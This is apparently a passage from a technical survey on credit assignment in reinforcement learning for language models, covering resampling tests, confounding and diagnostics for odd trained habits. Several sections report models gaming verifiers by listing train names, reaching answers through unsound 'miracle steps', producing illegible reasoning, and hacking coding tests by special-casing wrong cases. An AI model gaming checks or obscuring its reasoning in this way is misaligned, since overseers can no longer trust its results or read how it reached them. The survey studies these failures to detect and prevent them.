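The alternative matters a great deal. For the good search in the running example, three reasonable choices give three different effects:

| Alternative | Success rate after it | Effect of the good search |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw from the policy | 1/2 | +1/6 |
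| A bad search | 0 | +2/3 |
| The same search in other words | 2/3 | 0 |

Only the first effect is the advantage. If the alternative is always a different action drawn from the policy, the effect is the advantage divided by 1 − π, where π is the probability the policy gives the original action. Here that is 1/6 ÷ 1/4 = 2/3. An action the policy almost always takes can therefore have a large effect but a tiny advantage.

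The continuation policy should be the checkpoint that generated the episode, at the same temperature, because a later checkpoint may recover from mistakes that the original could not. The length limit also matters. If every continuation had the same limit, a late prefix would have more room in total than an early one, and its success rate could rise for that reason alone. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study of chains of thought, avoids this by subtracting the length of each prefix from a total of 32,000 tokens.

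In step 6, it is best to compare the differences in credit between actions from the same prefix, because an equal excess for all of them only acts as a baseline. GRPO gave the three good searches +1, +1 and −1, an average of +1/3, and gave the bad search −1. The difference is 4/3, twice the true effect of 2/3, because GRPO divided by a standard deviation of 1/2. GRPO therefore passes the test on average. The match is exact here because the four rewards happen to match the true probabilities. GRPO fails the test in individual episodes, since C's good search got the same credit as D's bad one.

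A developer should report both results, because more episodes will average out errors in single credits but not an error in the average itself.

Measuring a small effect takes so many continuations that checking the credit of a single token is rarely worthwhile. It is more practical to draw a few hundred units at random, from both failed and successful episodes, and fit a line that predicts the measured effect from the assigned credit. Noise in the measured effects makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. The continuations must be new, because if the developer reused the ones from which VinePPO computed its credit, the credit and the measured effect would share the same sampling errors and agree more closely than they should.

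### What the comparison identifies

Zhang writes the effect as

Δ = E[ R(a) − R(a′) | same restored state ]

where a is the original action, a′ is an alternative from a stated distribution, and R is the final reward of the episode that follows. The survey's first proposition gives the conditions for measuring Δ. Both branches must start from the same effective state, meaning everything that can influence what happens next. They must also share the continuation policy, the length limit, the grader and the treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of Δ.

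Comparing a branch that keeps a step with one that replaces it is a controlled experiment, and a valid way to estimate the step's effect. Using the same random numbers in both branches may reduce the noise, but it doesn't change the quantity being estimated. The result applies only to the chosen alternative, policy and grader, so a claim that a step "matters" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

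The second proposition is that records of text, actions and rewards, without any rerun, can leave even the sign of an effect unknown. Zhang's proof uses a hidden variable, which we can picture as a switch that is equally likely to be in position A or B. The agent can use tool A or tool B, and it always picks the one that matches the switch and succeeds.

Two worlds fit this record. In one, tool B always works and tool A works only when the switch is at A, so choosing B raises the success rate by 1/2. In the other, the roles are reversed and choosing B lowers it by 1/2. Every transcript is the same in both worlds, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

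The proof is correct, but it depends on the agent's choice matching a switch that the record doesn't contain. A freshly sampled token can't match it, because given the full context the model received, the choice depends only on the model's probabilities and a random draw. Suppose the agent instead picks each tool half the time, whatever the position of the switch. In the first world, tool B then succeeds every time and tool A half the time, and in the second world the reverse is true. The transcripts now reveal the sign, even though the switch is still hidden and affects the reward.

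The same randomization makes outcome-only credit correct on average, so the proposition doesn't undermine GRPO or other methods that learn from fresh samples with their complete context. Zhang states the exception for comparisons where the choice is independent of the possible outcomes given the recorded state, and where each action has some chance of occurring. Fresh samples meet the first condition by construction. They meet the second in principle, though an action with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever appear.

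### When the record leaves something out

The assigned credit can be wrong when the choice depended on something missing from the record that also affected the result other than through the choice. This problem is most common with logged data. Suppose half the episodes in a log come from a strong model and half from a weak one, and the log doesn't name the model. The strong model double-checks its answer in 90% of its episodes and succeeds in 80%. The weak model double-checks in 10% and succeeds in 40%. Double-checking has no effect on either model's success rate.

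In the pooled log, episodes with a double-check succeed 76% of the time and the others 44%. An analyst would attribute the 32-point difference to double-checking, which caused none of it. Double-checking would look helpful even if it lowered the success rate by five points. A milder version of this error can occur in asynchronous training, where one batch contains episodes from several versions of the policy. Recording the policy version for each episode and comparing only episodes from the same version solves the problem.

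Truncated context can make the assigned credit wrong if the policy had more text than the analyst, critic or judge does. For example, an early tool result missing from the saved history may have influenced both a later search and the final answer. If the policy also received only the shortened context, its choice didn't depend on the missing text, and the randomization argument still applies.

Reasoning that an agent framework deletes between turns can also bias the comparison, depending on how long it stays in the context. Suppose the model notes in its first turn that two bridges share a name. The note stays in the context for the next two turns and prompts both a careful search and a careful answer. The framework then deletes it before saving the episode. In the saved record, careful searches go with right answers even if the search contributed nothing. If the framework instead deletes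 the note before the next turn begins, the note can affect the reward only through the action the model has already taken, so comparing the rewards that follow different actions remains valid. Developers can avoid having to work out which case applies by saving the exact input of every model call.

### Noise from re-feeding a prefix

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested whether re-feeding a text prefix restores the model's original state. While a model writes, the inference engine caches intermediate results for the earlier tokens. When the trainer re-feeds the prefix, the engine recomputes those results in larger blocks, often alongside different requests. This changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors and makes the next token's probabilities differ slightly from the originals.

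The experiment used GSM8K problems and looked at tokens where the model's two most likely options had similar probabilities. Each token's credit was the success rate of K continuations after it minus that of K continuations after the best alternative. Matteson estimated this credit three times with the same random seeds, first twice from the cached state and then once after re-feeding the prefix. The table shows how often the second and third estimates each differed in sign from the first. Zero counts as its own sign, and tokens for which every estimate was zero are left out.

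| Model and setting | Repeat from cache (%) | Re-fed prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 8 | 10.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K = 16 | 23.0 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no sampling noise, K = 1 | 13.8 | 40.2 |
| GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B, K = 4 | 9.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 20.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant kernels, K = 4 | 0 | 0 |

Re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement, or 7 to 21 points if we count only tokens whose first estimate was nonzero. This narrower count excludes tokens whose estimate was zero at first but nonzero in the re-fed run. The last row used batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of how the engine groups requests. With these kernels, all three runs were identical, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences.

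Although these rates are high, most of the changes were between zero and a small nonzero value. Credit changed sign in at most 6.2% of cases. The average change in the main test was −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.006, so there is no clear sign of bias.

The shared seeds also affect how to read the table, because they remove most of the sampling noise that an ordinary trainer would have. For a token with no effect, a success rate of 1/2 and four continuations per branch, two estimates with fresh seeds would differ in sign 66% of the time, even without rounding errors. Re-feeding mainly changes which continuation a given seed produces, so it does little harm to a method that draws new continuations anyway. VinePPO's averages over hundreds of episodes should be safe from this effect.

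Choosing individual tokens is riskier. Matteson selected the tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main test, the sets from the cached and re-fed runs overlapped by 0.68 (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set), while the sets from two cached runs overlapped by 0.84. For Phi-4-mini, the overlap was 0.34 between cached and re-fed runs and 0.63 between two cached runs. In every disagreement, at least one estimate was within 1/K of the cutoff, so the selection was already sensitive to small changes in the estimates.

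The study covers one type of task, one inference engine and one type of GPU, and it never compared two re-fed runs with each other. Matteson also develops a tool for saving a model's cached state, but first recommends batch-invariant kernels, which other people built. The paper's easiest advice to follow is to repeat an identical batch and report how much the results differ. For a credit test, it makes sense to repeat the batch once with the same seeds, to isolate numerical noise, and once with new seeds, to include sampling noise, which is usually larger.

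### Where the value changes in a chain of thought

Two studies have applied this kind of resampling to whole chains of thought, without training on the results. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 responses from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The responses were one right and one wrong answer to each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers sampled 100 continuations for each sentence, or nearly 290,000 for 20 responses of that length.

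Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers from continuations that kept the sentence with those from continuations that replaced it. The importance was the distance between the two distributions of answers. Because a resampled sentence often has the same meaning as the original, they used only replacements that differed enough in meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer most. Calculations had less influence, because the plan had usually settled which calculation would follow.

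A method that uses less compute, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. In one problem, the model had to count the binary digits of the hexadecimal number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. Its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the success rate of the continuations jumped, because that leads to the right answer, 19. The forced answers didn't show this jump because the model hadn't done the conversion yet. IGPO has the same weakness, and RREDCoT may share it, because part of its score also depends on an immediate answer.

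Importance in this sense differs from credit in two ways. The distance between distributions has no sign, so a sentence that leads the model into an error can score as high as one that corrects an error. The filter also compares each sentence only with different ones, so a sentence the model nearly always writes gets more weight than its advantage would give it. Two other measures, based on the model's attention, correlated with the resampling results at only about 0.2.

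Bachmann and colleagues kept the sign. What they call the *potential* of a partial chain of thought is its value, which they estimated from 128 continuations. They followed it through correct responses to the 2024 AIME questions, leaving out questions a model always solved. The columns give the share of responses with each pattern:

| Model | Steady rise (%) | Sharp rise (%) | Sharp drop (%) | Rise only at the very end (%) |
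|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15 | 55 | 41 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 62 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17 | 37 | 40 | 5 |

Each sharp drop marks a passage that made success less likely, in a response that still ended correctly. Outcome-only credit reinforces that passage along with the rest. Late rises usually came from guesses. In one response, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length without improving its chances, then correctly guessed 80. Nearly all the true credit belongs to the last few tokens of that response.

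Small dips in these curves mean little, because near a value of 1/2 the difference between two estimates, each from 128 continuations, has a standard error of about six percentage points. The sharp rises are more informative, and some were in surprising places. When a Qwen2.5 model solved a difficult system of equations, its potential rose only slightly. It rose much more when the model substituted the result into an earlier equation, because the model solved the system reliably but often failed at this easier step. A human or a language-model judge would probably have credited solving the system instead.

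The paper also proves that, on average over correct responses, the potential never falls from one token to the next. This does not show that the average step helps, because the average excludes incorrect responses. In the running example, the first search changes the value by +1/6 three times in four and by −1/2 otherwise. The average change is 0, as it always is for actions sampled from the policy. But every successful episode began with a good search, so the average is +1/6 over successes and −1/6 over failures. A credit test that draws its units only from successful episodes will therefore make almost any unit look useful.

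### Comparing whole training runs

Even when a method passes these tests, a developer still has to find out whether better credit leads to a better model. Published comparisons often leave this uncertain. Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| An ablation of the credit-assignment component | 39 |
| The method's extra cost, in numbers | 21 |
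| The same model, data and budget for the baseline | 19 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents and multi-agent systems. Another seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures how much one trained model's test score varies but not how much training runs differ. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and a missing detail doesn't mean a method fails. But many leads in this field are only two or three points. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods' mean scores over three runs each has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a two-point lead could be chance.

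A fair comparison needs the following:

- Both methods start from the same model and use the same training tasks, grader and version of the environment.
- Both have the same sampling budget, which includes every continuation and tool call that serves only to estimate credit. The compute for critics and judges counts as well.
- If one method uses reference solutions or stored successes, the baseline gets them too, for example as responses to imitate.
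- The developer tries equally many learning rates for each method and fixes the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance.
- Each method gets at least three training runs, the minimum Zhang recommends for estimating the spread.

Another control would be to shuffle an episode's credits among its turns after computing them. This keeps the total and range of the credits the same but assigns them to the wrong turns. If training with shuffled credits beats GRPO by as much as the original method does, the gain came from something other than which turns received the credit, such as larger updates.

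## How misplaced credit shows in a training run

Developers rarely begin with a credit test. More often, a trained model has picked up an odd habit, such as searching twice for every fact, and someone wants to know why. In the running example, three different faults could produce that habit:

- *Wrong reward.* The grader gives a small bonus for each valid search, so even exact advantages would favor a second one.
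- *Misattributed credit.* The grader checks only the answer, but a critic overrates the prefix after the redundant search, so the search gets credit it didn't earn.
- *Spillover.* On other questions, where sources disagree, a second search really does help and deserves its credit. The habit then spreads to the bridge question through the shared parameters.

A better credit method can repair only misattributed credit. With a wrong reward, it would teach the wrong behavior faster.

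To detect a wrong reward, a developer can regrade finished episodes by a stricter standard and look for high-reward episodes that fail it. A credit test on the action detects misattributed credit. If a habit passes both tests on some tasks but also appears on tasks where it doesn't help, spillover is likely. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint without the tasks where the habit helps would confirm spillover if the habit no longer appeared on the others.

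Steps often get the wrong credit, but this alone doesn't explain a lasting habit, because the errors can average out. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) evaluated the steps in 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B generated. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% were correct. Outcome-only credit would give these steps the wrong sign.

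### A wrong reward with accurate credit

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a wrong reward. Each task describes a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asks for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier, a program that checks the answer, tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

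The test renames every train and car but keeps properties such as color, then rechecks the same answer. An answer that only lists names fails because the names have changed, while a real rule still works. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no training of this kind, produced none.

Those models differ in many other ways, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap opened during training between rewards on the original tasks and on the renamed ones. With a verifier that used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

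The names in the list raised the expected reward, so their positive credit was accurate. Resampling them would confirm this, and a developer who ran only that test would find nothing wrong.

### Responses that grow longer

Responses may get longer during training because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which penalizes long wrong answers too little. They may also get longer because longer reasoning succeeds more often.

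Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, study a task where longer responses clearly help. The model must multiply a row of bits, each +1 or −1. Some of its pretraining examples give only the answer, and the rest show the running product bit by bit. With 50 bits, the model learns the long method but can only guess when it answers directly.

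Suppose a quarter of the training examples are long. The trained model writes a long response a quarter of the time and is right almost every time it does. Its short responses are right half the time, so its overall accuracy is about 62.5%, and long responses make up about 0.25/0.625 = 40% of its right answers. If each round of training teaches the model to imitate its own right answers, its share of long responses rises to about 40%, then 57%, then 73%, because the ratio of long responses to short ones roughly doubles each round.

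In the experiments, GRPO quickly raised accuracy from chance to 100%, while the typical response grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO assigned credit correctly, because the decision to write out the steps had a positive advantage. The case is less clear for ordinary mathematics problems, where a short solution is often enough.

A developer can get a first hint of why responses are getting longer by comparing the lengths of right and wrong responses to the same question in the logs. Dividing by response length mainly lengthens wrong responses. If longer reasoning helps, the longer responses to a question should succeed more often, although a model may also write more when it is struggling, which would hide the benefit.

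A more reliable test is to restart from a checkpoint and divide the loss by a constant instead of the response length. Both causes can be present in the same run, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO suggests. Before running this test, the developer should check that the reward doesn't include points for each step, because such points can also encourage padding.

### Agents that repeat themselves

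In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a failure they call the *echo trap*. An agent's reasoning starts out varied but shrinks to a few fixed phrases, and its performance eventually collapses.

In one study, researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three small tasks: a bandit task, where the agent chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs; Sokoban; and Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Each batch had 16 episodes for each of eight starting states, with up to five turns per episode. Both PPO and GRPO improved early on the bandit task and Sokoban and then collapsed, PPO later than GRPO. Neither collapsed on WebShop.

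The earliest warning of collapse was usually a drop in reward variation between episodes from the same start. With PPO on Frozen Lake, this variation dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was still near its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On the bandit task, variation was lowest around step 70, before the reward peaked at step 120. On Sokoban, variation and reward fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning. The size of the gradient spiked at step 90 on Frozen Lake, 110 on Sokoban and 170 on the bandit task, and recovery was unlikely after these spikes.

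Low variation also occurs when the policy has mastered the task, so it has to be interpreted alongside the success rate. Training only on the starting states with the most varied rewards helped in either case. On Frozen Lake, PPO stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100 when training used the top 75% of starting states, and it didn't collapse when training used the top half.

Wang, Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward for task success can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error, since some episodes with incoherent reasoning earned high rewards. If so, the incoherent reasoning was wrongly credited. In Sokoban, the average chain of thought also shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps, but some of the lost reasoning may have had no value. An agent trained without a chain of thought solved 20.7% of puzzles, compared with 21.5% for the agent that reasoned.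 If the reasoning didn't affect success, its true advantage was zero, so dropping it wasn't a mistake.

Repetition can also be hard to see. A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes agents whose reasoning still varied between attempts at the same task but no longer depended on which task they were given. Entropy stays high in this case, so tracking it doesn't reveal the problem.

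One test computes how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, its own prompt should usually give it the highest probability. If the reasoning is a template, this happens only by chance, or once in 64 times for a batch of 64 prompts. The share of reasoning that was most likely under its own prompt fell before performance did. Across runs, a related measure correlated at +0.39 with final success, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

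The paper's explanation is that when rewards barely vary, credit is close to zero and the update consists mostly of *regularization* terms, which keep the policy near its starting point or keep its entropy up. These terms act on every prompt alike. This would be a fourth kind of fault, because the change wouldn't come from the reward.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Filtering out prompts with low reward variation raised average success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. In another experiment, four runs each trained on a quarter of the prompts, and the runs with less reward variation did worse. But a run without informative rewards would learn less even without regularization. Changing the strength of the regularization mostly affected entropy and had little effect on how much the reasoning depended on the prompt, which is evidence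 against regularization as the main cause.

A developer who sees repetition can run the prompt-matching test first, then replace some of the repeated passages and let the policy continue from there. If the success rate doesn't change, the passages are harmless filler. If the success rate rises, their true advantage is negative, and the developer should check whether training gave them positive credit on average. Repeated failed tool calls can also come from a baseline that gives longer episodes more weight.

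### Right answers after unsound steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and a reward for right answers only. Four annotators then examined responses that had reached the right answer and recorded 131 flaws of six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was an operation whose conditions the model hadn't checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were *Miracle Steps*, where the reasoning breaks down and the right result appears with no derivation.

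To find out where these results came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test. Random guessing can't explain this, since on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws.

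This suggests that the model had memorized some answers in pretraining and gave them when its derivation failed. Mang and colleagues stress that the link is only a correlation, because easy problems or good rules of thumb could have the same effect.

If the model jumps to an answer it recalls, the jump raises its chance of success. An accurate credit method would reinforce it, so the problem is the reward, which doesn't measure whether the derivation is sound. Positive credit for an arithmetic slip that happened not to affect the answer, however, is misattributed, because the slip contributed nothing. Resampling the step separates the two cases, because success should fall when a recalled answer is replaced but stay about the same when a harmless slip is replaced.

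The paper's remedy supports this reading. It replaces the answer check with a model that scores the whole response from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. The rest of the training setup stayed the same. Changing the reward cut Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 without scoring steps separately. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the responses became longer and more detailed.

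On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and judged which solutions were sound. A manual check found no bias toward the new model, but with so many attempts per problem, even rare errors by the judge could inflate both figures.

### Scores that rise under random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by about 24.

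Random rewards carry no information about which actions help. Every action has an average credit of zero, so the average policy gradient is zero. Any consistent improvement has to come from another part of the training or from a flaw in how the developers measured it.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the accuracy gains from spurious rewards to clipping, which leaves the probabilities of likely tokens more room to rise than those of unlikely ones. This could strengthen habits from pretraining, such as reasoning by writing code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the paper, the share of responses that reasoned in code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it.

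Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and scores often improved without clipping. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the experiment, because the unclipped part is random and averages out over many updates, while a small, consistent bias adds up.

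Another explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, summarizes the evidence. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct, random and inverted rewards on a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, and only correct rewards gave stable gains.

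*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals and argues that this training switches it from reasoning to recalling answers. But the paper assumes part of that conclusion by treating questions whose answers went from wrong to right as leaked.

Chen, Li and colleagues think the model's initial strength matters more. A version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before its unclipped training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, improved less. However, they write that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on this test, so its improvement could still come from memorization.

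Their theory also explains less than they claim. It measures how much useful credit random rewards destroy in a group of responses, and the expected loss is the same whether 2 or 14 of the 16 responses are right. Even if the loss were smaller for a strong model, that could explain why random rewards harm it less, but not why they improve it.

Part of the gain may not need training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model prompted with a few worked examples.

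The cause is still unsettled, but the result means a 20-point rise on MATH-500 doesn't show that a credit method gave these models useful information. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings would show how much the score rises without that information. The developer should also use a test newer than the model, a second model family and a well-prompted baseline.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

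Some models trained with outcome rewards produce chains of thought that drift into sentence fragments, unrelated words and mixed languages, then give a clear answer. The reasoning usually starts out clear and gets worse as it goes on. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3-235B sometimes did this, while six Claude models did not. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, almost never did, so reinforcement learning is a likely cause.

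The strange text has three main possible explanations. It could have no function. Outcome-only credit doesn't make such text more or less likely on average, so it can become more common by chance, and the reward won't correct this. It could also be a cue that triggers the next useful step without stating it, perhaps left over from earlier training. Or it could be a compressed code that lets the model reason better than it can in ordinary language.

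When QwQ had to answer using only its reasoning up to the first illegible passage, it gave 36% more wrong answers. This is some evidence that the illegible text isn't pure noise, but it isn't strong, because the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Across 100 attempts at each question, the readability of the reasoning had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the answer was right. If the illegible text were a private code that worked better than readable reasoning, the less readable attempts should have been right more often.

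A better test would replace only the illegible passage, either with a readable paraphrase or with unrelated text of the same length, and let the policy continue. If the success rate stays the same with both, the passage did nothing. If it falls only with the unrelated text, the content mattered. If it falls with both, the exact wording may have worked as a cue, although the unfamiliar text could also have disrupted the model. Paraphrasing some readable passages would show how large that disruption is.

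If people need to read the reasoning to supervise the model, the reward is also incomplete, because it depends only on the answer. A penalty for unreadable text could fix this, but it could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good and has little to do with how it reaches the answer.

### Symptoms, faults and tests

| Symptom | Likely fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers pass the verifier without solving the task | Wrong reward | Rename the objects and grade the same answer again |
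| Responses keep growing after the reward levels off | Misattributed credit from dividing by length | Restart from a checkpoint with a constant divisor |
| Responses grow as the reward rises | Possibly none | Compare success by length within each question |
| Reasoning is the same for every task | Misattributed credit or regularization | Match reasoning to prompts, then vary the regularization |
| Right answers follow unsound steps | Wrong reward if the step raises success, otherwise misattributed credit | Resample the step |
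| Scores rise under random rewards | Existing habits, memorized answers or a weak baseline | Use a new test, a second model family and better prompts |
| Reasoning becomes illegible | Incomplete reward, or noise that the credit doesn't remove | Replace the passage with a paraphrase or unrelated text |
| A useful habit appears where it doesn't help | Spillover | Retrain without the tasks where it helps |

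## Inferring which behaviors a run reinforced

One way to find out what a training run reinforced is to read its high-reward episodes and list the behaviors they share. A behavior can be on that list without having raised the reward or become more common during training.

Suppose the policy in the running example repeats its search after one good search in three. Episodes with a redundant search then succeed 67% of the time and the others 44%, although the redundant search never changes the outcome. The gap arises because the policy repeats only good searches, so all the episodes with bad searches are in the other group. Collecting more episodes doesn't remove the gap, but comparing only episodes that have already found the right page does, because they succeed two times in three with or without the redundant search. On average, GRPO doesn't make the redundant search more likely.

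It helps to ask separately whether a behavior raised the reward, whether training made it more common, and whether the trained model would perform worse without it.

### OpenAI's creature metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

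A playful prompt alone could produce such a ratio, so OpenAI also examined outputs from its reinforcement learning runs. For each task, it compared how the reward signals scored outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs on the same task rules out the explanation that certain tasks both invite creatures and earn high scores. But a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have depended on that playfulness rather than the word. The percentage is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor. Twenty-one coin tosses would give at least 16 heads about 1.3% of the time, and searching through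 several reward signals makes a chance result more likely. A stronger test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary noun in otherwise identical responses and score them again.

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words also became more common without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion during training. Training would have this effect if it added the same amount to the word's logit in both conditions, because that multiplies any small probability by the same factor. This case seems to combine two of the three faults that can produce an odd habit, with a wrong reward under the Nerdy prompt and spillover everywhere else.

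The habit could also reach later models through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. An audit of only one model's rewards can therefore miss where a habit began.

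GPT-5.4's mentions of creatures dropped in mid-March, when OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring it changed the prompt, not the model. In training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. It reports no run with only one of these changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### More hacking from honest answers

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025), a model cheated more often after being trained only on honest solutions.

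The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with the test cases in the prompt, and one test case in each problem was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem, picked an honest one where they could, and used a language-model judge and a manual check to remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 solutions, each with its reasoning. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions twice, once with the original system prompt and once without it.

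On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the original prompt hacked less than before, and the model trained without it hacked significantly more. The model trained without the prompt hacked nearly as often as one trained with the prompt only on hacks. This similarity is less striking because the hack-only run may have just taught the model to obey the prompt.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. Trained without the system prompt, the model learned to think about passing tests even when not asked to.

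This was supervised training on filtered samples, not reinforcement learning. The two are similar in that imitating the kept solutions gives each of their tokens a credit of 1 and each token of a discarded solution 0, as REINFORCE would. But REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average only if the policy generated the samples under the prompt it trains on. Here, a different prompt produced them, so imitation pulls the policy toward whatever behavior that prompt elicited.

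Training on honest samples can increase hacking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model considers special-casing in 10% of attempts under the ordinary prompt and 56% under the encouraging one, and hacks half the time when it considers it, so the hack rates are 5% and 28%. Of every 100 attempts under the encouraging prompt, the filter removes the 28 hacks and leaves 72 solutions, 28 of which (39%) still consider special-casing. Training on these solutions moves the share of ordinary-prompt attempts that consider special-casing from 10% toward 39%, and the chance that the model then hacks from a half toward 0. If the share reaches 39% when the chance has fallen only to a quarter, the hack rate doubles from 5% to about 10%. Longer training could bring it back down.

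The results on other models fit this account. Training on the same samples without the system prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model hacked more after this training than after training with the prompt. These results also count against a purely *subliminal* effect, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, because such effects usually require the model that generated the data and the model trained on it to share a base model.

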